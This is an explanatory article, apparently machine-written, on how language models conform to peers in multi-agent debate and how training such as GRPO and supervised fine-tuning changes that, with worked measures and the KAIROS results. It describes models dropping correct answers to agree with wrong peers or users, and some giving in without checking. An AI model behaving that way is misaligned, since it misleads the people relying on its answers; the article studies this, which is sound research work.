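# How multi-agent debate and self-play reinforcement learning change conformity in language models

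## What is conformity among language models, and how can group training affect it?

A language model conforms when it changes its answer because other models gave a different one, rather than because they gave good reasons for it. Developers now often run several models on one problem and let them read each other's work before they settle on an answer. They hope the models will catch each other's mistakes, but sometimes the models pass the mistakes on instead.

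*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of conformity. A woman reports that 48 people attended a concert, and her friend replies that this overstates the true number by 20%. One copy of GPT-3.5 correctly solved 1.2x = 48 to get 40. Another copy subtracted 20% from 48 and got 38.4. Each copy then read the other's solution. The first copy wrote that the other had misread the percentage, but it then repeated the other's calculation and changed its answer to 38.4. In the next round, both copies settled on 38 because the number of people had to be whole.

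In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang showed models the answers of six peers who all chose the same wrong option. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could pick out the sarcastic sentence of a pair when it answered alone, but it chose the other sentence after seeing the peers choose it. When asked why, it wrote that the others' answers had influenced it. Such self-reports are poor evidence, however. When the researchers questioned models about cases where they had gone along with the group, Llama 3 70B reported the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model of similar size, in 7 of 260.

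### Conformity and persuasion

If a model's own account settles little, the experiment has to distinguish conformity from persuasion. In the concert problem, the peer gave both a number and an argument, so an observer can't tell which one changed the first copy's answer. One remedy is to withhold the argument. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions alone. They then put each copy through three separate follow-ups on the questions where the copies disagreed. In one, the copy reconsidered its answer without seeing its peers' responses; in another, it saw only their answers; and in the third, it saw their answers and reasoning.

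Reconsideration alone changed 37% of answers. A study that ignores this spontaneous revision will wrongly attribute some changes to peers. Of the answers that stayed the same after reconsideration, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the model saw peers' answers without their reasoning. These are the clearest cases of conformity. Another 487 answers changed only when the model could read the peers' reasoning. These changes suggest persuasion, but not always by good reasoning, since 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right.

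Conforming is sometimes reasonable. Agreement among five peers is some evidence that they are right, and a model that cannot work out the answer may do well to follow them. Psychologists call this informational influence and distinguish it from normative influence, where a person goes along to fit in. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, built tasks to tell the two apart and found signs of normative influence as well in up to five of six models. Their finding concerns which situations make a model conform, and doesn't settle whether a model can want to fit in.

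Sycophancy is related to conformity, but it means agreeing with the user. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, point out that training on human preferences can teach a model to please the person it is answering, but does not reward it for gaining the approval of a third party in the conversation. A method that reduces sycophancy therefore may not reduce conformity, and vice versa.

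### How a debate runs

Most research on the subject uses some version of multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to get better answers out of existing models. Each participating model is an agent, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Every agent answers the question alone and shows its reasoning.
2. A program pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt.
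3. Every agent answers again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for one or more rounds.
4. The program takes a majority vote over the last answers.

An agent's response in round *t* depends on the question and on all the agents' responses, including its own, from round *t* − 1. The pasted text, called the peer context, is the only way one agent can affect another.

Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds, which raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single copy to 82%. A vote among three copies without discussion reached 69%. On school word problems, one copy scored 77%, the vote 81% and debate 85%, a smaller gain that barely exceeded the margins of error. In some debates every agent started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, so debate can do more than spread an answer that one agent already had.

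They also noticed that the agents were "agreeable", and suggested that this might come from training chat models to follow instructions and please human raters. The prompt's wording affected how readily the agents agreed. They agreed quickly when told to answer "based off" the others' opinions. When the prompt offered those opinions as "additional advice", the agents were more stubborn, and the debates ran longer and ended in better answers. This suggests that agreeing too easily may make answers less accurate.

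Later results have been less favorable to debate, and part of its benefit seems to come from reconsidering an answer, which an agent can do alone. When Hao and colleagues compared group votes on 4,900 questions, debate with full reasoning and solitary reconsideration both scored 77.35%, but debate used 57% more text. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that, on a hard set of general-knowledge questions, agents correcting themselves in isolation matched or beat debating agents for all three models tested.

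### What happens to models nobody trained for debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, asked what happens when debaters differ in ability. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. In each of five runs, the groups answered 100 common-sense questions, 100 general-knowledge questions and 100 school mathematics questions. The researchers compared the majority vote before discussion with the majority vote after two rounds of debate.

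On the common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after talking. Across all three tasks, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. Some of these drops are under a point and could be noise, but others are larger. For example, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Mathematics was the only task on which most groups improved, with gains in six of the ten. In many groups, accuracy kept falling from one round to the next.

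The decline happened because more agents went from right to wrong (a harmful flip) than from wrong to right (a helpful flip). An agent with the right answer was most likely to drop it when no other agent in the group shared it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) likewise reports that, across four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), agreeing peers mislead a model that was right much more easily than they correct one that was wrong. But Hao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o on questions where at least one peer had the right answer. The balance evidently depends a good deal on who the peers are and how often they are right.

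Wynn and colleagues also tried to reduce harmful flips by telling the agents that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximize their payoff. The flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

Soffer and colleagues published a more recent and more controlled experiment in September 2026. It copies the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s study, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors give a wrong answer. The experiment tests twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answers a question alone. If it is right, it sees the question again in a fresh conversation, after seven scripted peers have all named the same wrong letter without giving reasons. The questions come from nine tasks, ranging from comparing line lengths to logical deduction.

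On average the models adopted the wrong letter 13.3% of the time. When the instructions asked them to explain their reasoning before answering, the rate halved to 6.7%. Asch's human subjects conformed on about 32% of trials. Several things moved the models' rate:

- **Difficulty.** Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Larger models tended to conform less, apparently because they could solve more of the problems.
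- **Labels.** Telling the model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and the peers to "Group Green" cut conformity to 4.2%. When the peers were Blue as well, it rose to 16.4%.
- **Allies.** One peer with the right answer nearly freed Asch's subjects, whose rate dropped to 5.5%. The models' average hardly moved (14.1%). Models of 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less with an ally present, but the smaller ones mostly held on to the wrong answer until it was close to being outnumbered.

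The label result is hard to explain as a sensible weighing of evidence, because a color is unrelated to a peer's ability to do logic. When the model was asked to reason first, most of the label effects disappeared or nearly disappeared.

How often language models conform varies with the type of question. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open-weight models, with four peers all giving the same wrong answer. The models gave up 23% of their right answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, 55% on graduate-level science questions and 71% on short factual questions such as dates and names. Some of the abandoned answers must have been lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But the ordering fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that models yield most when they have no way to check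 the answer for themselves.

Those models are small by the standards of late 2026. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six leading ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in a sentence 100 times, then choose between two words after reading that the other participants had all picked the one it liked less. With ten participants, the share of choices going to the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted. The share rose by 30 points if the model had not written the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favorite, and did not rise if the meaning was far from the favorite's. These changes are not harmful flips, because a fill-in-the-blank sentence has no single right answer. But they show that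 even the strongest models conform more when the group's answer is plausible, and a capable peer's wrong answers tend to be plausible.

### How training could change the habit

It is unclear what, if anything, developers have taught these models about peers. Soffer and colleagues note that the published guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic cover whose instructions a model should follow, but not how much weight the model should give another agent's answer when they disagree. Conformity may be a by-product of other training, so it is natural to ask whether training aimed at discussion could change it.

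Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Transcripts of debaters who keep correct answers under pressure would teach a model to write like those debaters. Whether it would also learn when to give way depends on whether the transcripts include examples of debaters doing so.

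Reinforcement learning trains a model without example responses. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, is used to update the model's weights and need not appear in the model's prompt. The failed payoff prompt of Wynn and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about what training would do, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

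In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's final answer by comparing it with a known correct answer, typically giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This method suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The score doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so an answer copied from a peer gets the same score as one the model worked out itself.

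GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way to turn such scores into changes of weights. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division, the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The "group" in the name is this batch of attempts by one model, not a group of debaters. If the prompt shows peers who all give the same wrong answer and all eight attempts follow them, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. The model can therefore learn to resist wrong peers only on questions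 where it already sometimes does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. To discourage conformity, a pair could contain one reply that keeps a correct answer and one that abandons it, with the same peer responses in the prompt. A related method, KTO, needs only individual responses marked as good or bad.

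In self-play, one model, or several copies of it, plays every part in an interaction, such as both debaters or all five members of a panel. Any of the methods above can then train the model on the resulting interactions. The peers improve as the model does, and the developer doesn't have to write them, but copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots.

### What each reward pays for

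A learning method only pushes a model toward whatever earns reward, so its effect depends heavily on what is rewarded. Four kinds of reward recur in work on groups. The last column below gives the behavior that would earn an idealized, self-interested learner the highest average reward. These predictions are based on incentives alone. Real training may stop well short of them or find some other route to the reward, so experiments are needed to find out what it does.

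| Reward | What earns it | What a self-interested learner would do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-correctness reward | The agent's own answer is right | Switch whenever the peers' answer seems likelier to be right than its own |
| Team-correctness reward | The group's answer, or the answers its members give later, are right; every agent gets the same payment | Help right answers spread, and neglect its own answer when that cannot affect the result |
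| Consensus reward | The agent's answer matches the majority's, right or wrong | Give the answer it expects most of the others to give |
| Judge reward | A separate judge, human or model, finds the agent's side convincing | Argue whatever the judge will accept, and concede nothing that would lose the contest |

Rewarding a model for correct answers can increase or reduce its conformity, depending on the peers it trains with. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time alone, the majority of its group is right 80% of the time, and the model can't tell when the majority is right. Copying the majority yields an average reward of 0.8 per question, while ignoring it yields 0.6, so the model should learn to always copy, and its accuracy would go up. If the peers in training are instead right only 30% of the time, the model should learn to ignore them. Its resistance (the share of right answers it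 keeps) would then rise, while its utility (the share of wrong answers it corrects) would fall. Deciding case by case whether to follow the peers yields more reward than either policy only if the model can check the answers to some degree. On this reasoning, the choice of peers in training should matter about as much as the reward.

A team reward makes each agent's incentive to resist a wrong majority less clear. If four of five agents have settled on a wrong answer, the vote and the reward are the same whether the fifth holds out or gives in. Holding out increases the reward only if the agent's argument wins others over in a later round. A team reward might therefore improve agents' explanations more than their willingness to disagree with the majority.

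The consensus reward appears to reward conformity directly. It needs no answer key, so developers can use it on questions nobody has solved. It should raise accuracy when most agents start out right, by moving the rest toward the correct answer, but it reinforces an error that most agents share.

Rewarding agents for winning over a judge comes from a different line of work. Du and colleagues contrast their method with a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and others, in which agents argue and humans judge the debate to check the safety of powerful AI systems. An agent rewarded for winning has little reason to yield to its opponent, so it should conform to that opponent less. The drop should be the same whether the opponent is right or wrong, unless the truth is easier to defend before that judge.

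## How can one tell whether training has changed conformity?

To test predictions like these, researchers have a model answer each question alone and then again with its peers' answers in the prompt. They do this with the model as it was before training and with the trained version. Each time, every question falls into one of four cells:

| | Right after reading peers | Wrong after reading peers |
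|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | Kept a right answer | Harmful flip |
| **Wrong alone** | Helpful flip | Still wrong |

The table shows every change that affects accuracy, but it doesn't show some conformity, because a model that switches from one wrong answer to another stays in the bottom right cell.

### Three measures and how they interact

Three measures summarize the table. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) defined them for its KAIROS benchmark. Resistance (R) is the share of right answers kept, utility (U) is the share of wrong answers corrected, and the relative accuracy change is accuracy with peers minus accuracy alone, divided by accuracy alone.

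Let *p* be the model's accuracy alone. A share *p* of the questions start out right, and R of those stay right. The other 1 − *p* start out wrong, and U of those become right. Adding the two groups gives

accuracy with peers = p·R + (1 − p)·U

Subtracting *p* and dividing by *p* gives the relative accuracy change:

relative accuracy change = U·(1 − p)/p − (1 − R)

The first term is the gain from helpful flips and the second is the loss from harmful ones. As *p* rises, (1 − p)/p shrinks because the model has fewer errors for its peers to correct. The relative change therefore gets worse as a model becomes more accurate on its own, even if R and U stay the same.

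Here is an invented example with 2,000 questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 1,200 (p = 0.60) | 1,500 (p = 0.75) |
| Kept right answers | 900 (R = 0.75) | 1,080 (R = 0.72) |
| Harmful flips | 300 | 420 |
| Helpful flips | 240 (U = 0.30) | 175 (U = 0.35) |
| Still wrong | 560 | 325 |
| Accuracy with peers | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Relative accuracy change | −5% | −16% |

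The rows suggest different conclusions about how training changed this model. Its accuracy in a group rose by six points, which suggests it got better at working with others. Its resistance fell by three points, which suggests it became slightly easier to mislead, and its relative loss tripled, which suggests it became much more fragile. The last conclusion is the least justified, because the relative change would still have fallen to −15% if training had raised *p* to 0.75 and left R and U unchanged. Nearly all of the decline comes from the model having more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

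The relative change can switch sign this way. With R at 0.75 and U at 0.30, peers raise the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 55% of the time when answering alone, and lower it for any model that does better.

The drop in resistance might be due to chance. With 1,200 and 1,500 answers in the two groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points.

### Training changes which answers are at stake

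Even if a larger test confirms the drop in resistance, the model may not have become more willing to give up answers, because after training it starts out right on 300 more questions. If it keeps 75% of its original 1,200 correct answers, the same rate as before training, and 60% of the 300 new ones, it keeps 900 + 180 = 1,080 of 1,500, or 72%. It would also keep 1,080 if it kept 78% of the old answers and 48% of the new ones. In that case, it would have become harder to mislead on the questions it already answered correctly, even though its resistance score fell from 75% to 72%.

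Newly solved questions may well be ones the model only just gets right, and models easily abandon such answers. Hussain and Nielbo split right answers by whether the model had kept them when a single peer disagreed and was wrong. When four peers then agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 14.7% of the answers they had kept and 73.4% of the rest on a broad multiple-choice exam. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were 34.4% and 84.0%. This gap is partly built into the method, since a model that abandons an answer because of one wrong peer will usually do the same with four. But Hussain and Nielbo also estimate that lucky guesses make up roughly 12% of right answers on the exam and up to 57% on the science questions.

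Utility has the same problem in reverse. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it gets right. If training teaches the model to answer the easier questions it used to get wrong, its remaining errors may be harder for peers to correct.

Training can also make a model seem more resistant than it is by making it more confident in its answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They define the lead as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

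If an untrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a particular wrong answer 20%, the right answer's lead, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 3, or about 1.1. If training changes the probabilities to 80% and 10%, the lead grows to ln 8, or about 2.1. A suggestion that shifts the log ratio by 1.5 toward the wrong answer would then change the untrained model's answer but not the trained model's, even though it shifts both by the same amount. Yao and colleagues studied claims by users and third parties, not debates among models, but the same arithmetic applies.

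A researcher could take the questions that the model answers correctly on its own both before and after training, and compare its resistance on answers held with equal confidence. The researcher would report separately on questions that the model gets right only after training. Yao and colleagues sort each model's right answers into fifths by lead, which works well for comparing different suggestions put to one model. Comparing a model before and after training requires fixed cut-offs, because the top fifth of a more confident model's answers has larger leads than the top fifth of its predecessor's.

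The probability a model gives its first answer is a poor measure of confidence in some tests. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When they compared an answer that a model kept with one that it changed, the kept answer typically had the higher initial probability 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models changed more than half of even the answers with an initial probability above 99% when the prompt repeatedly asserted a wrong answer.

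Asking the same question many times seems to work better. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave leading commercial models short moral dilemmas, sampled 21 answers to each, and then had a simulated user push back. Across ten models, the pushback changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's samples had been split than when all 21 had agreed. Even full agreement doesn't prove that a model is certain, because a model that gives another answer up to 13% of the time could still plausibly produce 21 identical samples.

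A researcher can also avoid the selection problem by writing the model's first answer for it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 741 saved versions of open models from 30 lines of development. They gave every version each of two opposing verdicts in turn, so that all versions started from the same answers. However, a model may not hold the answer written for it. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model rarely gave on its own, most models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user wrote. A careless researcher would count these changes as conformity.

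Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base by different methods yielded on different questions, sometimes with similar average scores. A training method could therefore leave overall resistance unchanged while changing which questions a model yields on, and only a question-by-question comparison would reveal this.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Even on matched questions, a model would have changed some of its answers without any peers. Hao and colleagues designed their GPT-4o experiment to measure this spontaneous revision. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of those had complete records, which left 5,200 answers to track.

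All three follow-up prompts showed the copy its own previous answer and told it to reconsider. They differed only in what they added about the four peers: nothing (the control), their answers, or their answers and reasoning. Because the follow-ups ran in parallel, the researchers could sort each answer by the least information that changed it:

| Outcome | Answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
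|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on reconsideration alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held on reconsideration; changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held in both those cases; changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

Under the researchers' strict definition, only the 960 answers in the second row count as conformity. They are 29% of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration. A simple before-and-after count would have included all 2,436 answers (47%) that changed when the copies saw their peers' answers. More than half of those had also changed in the control condition, though not always to the same answer.

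In the control, the copies of GPT-4o reconsidered their answers without seeing any from peers. Of their 5,200 initial answers, 1,918 were right, and they gave up 452 of those on reconsideration. Their "resistance" would therefore be 76% even with no peer pressure. Of the 1,466 right answers they kept in the control, they gave up 295 (20%) when they saw peers' answers.

GPT-4o behaved similarly on 105 graduate-level science questions from another test, GPQA-Diamond. It changed 39% of its answers spontaneously and switched to a peer's answer on 29% of the rest. Other models differed widely. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on reconsideration, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Their conformity rates by the strict definition were about 22% and 39%, respectively.

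Qwen3-Plus changed 48% of its answers after seeing its peers' answers, but it changed more in the control condition, where it didn't see them. Simply subtracting the control rate from the rate with peers would therefore give it negative conformity. Looking only at answers that stay the same in the control condition avoids this problem.

The control has to match the peer condition closely, because wording alone can affect how often a model changes its answer. In a separate check on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider" it. Having the model reconsider each answer only once is also a weak test of stability. An answer that stays the same once might change on the next attempt, and if the new answer happens to match a peer's, the method counts the change as conformity.

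This correction can reverse the conclusion about a training method. In the invented example, harmful flips rose from 300 of 1,200 right answers (25%) to 420 of 1,500 (28%). Suppose a control shows that reconsideration without peers would have lost the untrained model 120 of its right answers and the trained model 300. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the same answers fail when peers are present. Peers then changed 180 of the untrained model's 1,080 stable answers (17%) and 120 of the trained model's 1,200 (10%). The trained model therefore conforms less, and its resistance fell because it became less consistent. A developer would want to fix inconsistency with different training than conformity.

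### What moved the model

The control accounts for answer changes that would happen without peers, but it doesn't show why the remaining changes happened. A model might check its work more carefully when a peer disagrees than when it is simply asked to reconsider. If it then finds a mistake, it has changed its answer for a good reason.

Huang and Zhang saw both kinds of behavior on arithmetic problems, again with a simulated user who disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most polite forms of pushback, the share of its replies with visible new working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish these behaviors. Visible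 working is imperfect evidence of what caused a change, but it is useful and easy to record.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on there being a peer. Hu and Qu inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer into a model's prompt and varied only who appeared to be speaking. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers when no speaker was named, 57.4% when each line was attributed to a numbered person, and 79.4% when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors. They gave up only 10.3% after a plain request to double-check, and 19.7% after six neutral reminders such as "Please review the question carefully."

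Most of the apparent deference to peers in these small models may therefore be a response to any answer asserted in the prompt. Training a model to resist its peers might then teach it to distrust all inserted text, including documents it should use. Testing the model with unattributed assertions before and after training would help show whether it has become more resistant to peers in particular or to inserted text in general.

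### What the peers have to offer

A model can adopt a right answer from its peers only if at least one of them has it. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 1,811 wrong answers did not change on reconsideration, and in 891 of those cases no peer had the right answer. Seeing peers' answers corrected 349, which is 19% of the 1,811 but 38% of the 920 cases where a peer had the right answer.

The researchers also constructed the peers' answers for 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, varying how many of the four peers were right. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peers were right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

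Utility therefore depends both on how often peers offer the right answer when the model is wrong and on how often the model then adopts it. If peers offer the right answer on half of the model's errors and the model adopts it 60% of the time, utility is 0.30. If they offer it on 58% of the errors, utility rises to about 0.35, as in the invented example, even though the model's adoption rate is still 60%. Training several copies together could easily raise the share of errors on which peers are right, by making the copies more accurate, or lower it, by leaving them with the same remaining errors.

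A model's resistance also depends on its peers' answers. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, four small models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when three of six peers were right and the others were split among different wrong answers. They gave up 62.9% when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer.

Scripted peers solve this problem, because a researcher can show identical peer answers to both versions of a model. The script should include peers who are right as well as peers who are wrong, because a model that resists wrong peers may just be ignoring peers altogether. When Qu and colleagues had six peers all give the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. Gemma looks far better on that test alone, but when all six peers were right, it corrected only 5.0% of its errors, while Qwen corrected 98.2%.

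Live debates are still useful for testing whether a group of trained models gives better answers. But they can't show on their own whether a change in conformity comes from a change in the model or in the other models it debates.

### Why votes and agreement are poor substitutes

Many studies of debate report only the accuracy of the group's final vote, which can stay the same even when debate changes many answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after solitary reconsideration and 45.9% after full debate. But compared with reconsideration, debate turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right ones wrong, so the group vote was equally accurate after both. The vote can also become more accurate without any change in conformity if training makes each agent more accurate alone.

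The rate of agreement is also a poor measure of conformity. Agents may agree because they conform, because they have each found the right answer, or because they are copies that make the same mistakes. Five copies of Llama 3 8B disagreed on only 67 of the 4,900 questions before seeing each other's answers. A researcher who measured only their final agreement might have mistaken it for extreme conformity.

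Training that makes agents agree more at the start of a debate leaves fewer disputed questions to study, and these are probably not the same questions that were disputed before training. A before-and-after comparison should therefore fix its list of questions in advance.

### The minimum a training study should report

A study that trains models in or for group discussion should report at least the following, for the model before and after training:

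- Accuracy alone and the counts in all four cells, on the same questions.
- The same figures for a comparison model that had equally long training on the same questions without peers. Otherwise the effect of discussion is mixed up with the effect of extra practice.
- Resistance and utility on questions whose initial correctness did not change, with resistance matched by confidence, and separate figures for newly solved questions.
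- The rate of spontaneous revision, from a control prompt with the same wording and no peers, ideally repeated several times per question.
- How often the peers offered the right answer, along with results for identical scripted peers who are all right in one condition and all wrong in another.
- Margins of error that treat the question as the unit. Five copies answering one question do not provide five independent pieces of evidence.

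## Does rewarding correct answers in the presence of peers reduce conformity?

The most detailed evidence comes from the KAIROS study, in which Song and colleagues trained five small open models to answer questions with other players' answers in the prompt. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate when they saw those answers, but their average resistance to being misled stayed about the same. Supervised fine-tuning on similar prompts made them much easier to mislead.

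### A quiz with scripted players

KAIROS simulates a quiz with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from nine sources, including logic puzzles, competition mathematics, social situations and riddles. The researchers first ask the model each question several times without other players, and treat its most common answer as its original answer. A program then writes a transcript in which the model and three to six other players have answered four earlier questions. It adds the other players' answers to the current question, and the model answers again.

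The players are not models. The program picks their answers by looking at the model's original answer and the answer key, and it uses three behaviors:

| Players' behavior | If the model was right alone | If the model was wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeat the right answer | Repeat the same wrong answer |
| Plausible opposition ("oppose-hard") | Give the wrong answer the model finds likeliest | Give a different, plausible wrong answer |
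| Easy opposition ("oppose-easy") | Give the wrong answer the model finds least likely | Give the right answer |

A model that starts out wrong therefore sees the right answer under only one of the three behaviors. If the behaviors are equally common and all the players on a question act alike, a model that accepts every right answer it sees but never corrects an error on its own has a utility of only 33%. The players are also right on a third of all questions, regardless of the model's accuracy, so a model that always copied them would score 33%.

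Both figures are approximate. The published pseudocode has each player draw a behavior separately, but the results are sorted by a single behavior per question. Also, two of the nine sources consist of yes-or-no questions, so an opposing player has no second wrong answer to give.

The researchers define trust as the share of earlier rounds in which the players gave the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer was correct. As trust rose from 0% to 100%, an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's resistance to a plausible wrong answer fell from 67.5% to 54.0%, and its resistance to an implausible one fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. When the players had the right answer and the model didn't, utility rose slightly, from 67.1% to 72.5%.

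Soffer and colleagues found a similar effect with group labels, as models yielded more to peers of their own "color". Past agreement is a better reason than color to believe someone, since players who always agree with a usually accurate model must usually be right too. But in this quiz, the program chooses the players' current behavior without regard to their history, so a model that learned only from rewards would do best to ignore that history.

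### The training runs

The five models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Song and colleagues trained them on 10,000 questions, including math word problems, riddles and questions about obscure facts and moral stories. The training questions came from different sources than the test questions.

Supervised fine-tuning paired each prompt, including the history and the players' answers, with a short templated reply giving the correct answer. For GRPO, the model wrote eight replies to each prompt, reasoning before it answered, and earned a reward for a correct final answer. Some GRPO runs left out the players. Others used a debate-style prompt and reward, in which the model had to argue with itself in several voices.

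The table averages the results in the 2025 paper over the five models and nine sources.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with peers | 53.3% | 44.3% | −9.0 |
| GRPO without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| GRPO with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |
| Debate-style GRPO without peers | 61.9% | 53.4% | −8.5 |
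| Debate-style GRPO with peers | 61.7% | 57.0% | −4.7 |

### Why imitation may teach copying

Supervised fine-tuning cut resistance by about 16 points and raised utility by about 7. The results for each behavior look more like copying than open-mindedness. When the players supported a right answer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's resistance rose from 81% to 100%. When the players offered a right answer that the smaller Llama had missed, its utility rose from 44.1% to 94.5%. Against plausible wrong answers, the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than the originals.

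The untrained Qwen kept only 81% of its right answers even when the other players agreed with them. Those changes can't be conformity, and they suggest that the model often revises its answers spontaneously. KAIROS has no control in which the model answers again without peers, so its resistance figures include an unknown amount of this instability.

The training replies contained an answer but no reasoning, which may explain the copying. When a model can neither recall nor work out the answer, as must often happen with obscure facts, the players' answers are its only clue. They are right about a third of the time, slightly better than a random guess among four options. Under GRPO, by contrast, a model that works out its answer is right about two-thirds of the time by the end of training, so copying earns much less reward than reasoning.

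The researchers did not test this explanation. They could have fine-tuned on replies with worked solutions, or fine-tuned without any players. The supervised runs also used a learning rate almost seven times that of the GRPO runs, so they may simply have changed the models more.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, using similar settings. Both methods improved performance in mathematics and weakened it on tests that depend on knowledge, but supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect on both. The loss was severe in KAIROS, where the larger Llama, answering alone, fell from 58% to 32% accuracy on a test of factual questions after supervised fine-tuning. A model that has lost knowledge has more reason to rely on other players' answers.

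### What the correctness reward changed

GRPO training with peers raised accuracy by more than nine points when peers were present. Song and colleagues report that it brought average resistance to within a point of the untrained models' and kept some of the gain in utility. Models trained with GRPO without peers scored slightly higher than those trained with peers when answering alone, but four points lower when peers were present.

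The wide gap after training without peers might seem to show that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more conformist. It need not. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was right 64.0% of the time alone and 58.4% with peers. Its utility was about 30%, judging by an average over the three behaviors at high trust, which implies a resistance of about 74%. If training had changed neither rate, a model that was right 77.5% of the time alone would score

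0.775 × 0.74 + 0.225 × 0.30 = 64%

with peers. The Qwen trained without peers did score 77.5% alone, and it scored 65.5% with them. Training seems to have given it more right answers to lose without making it much more or less willing to give them up.

The same calculation also predicts about 64% for the Qwen trained with peers, which was right 76.4% of the time when answering alone. It actually scored 71.5%, so practice with peers appears to have changed how this model responded to them, through higher resistance, higher utility or both.

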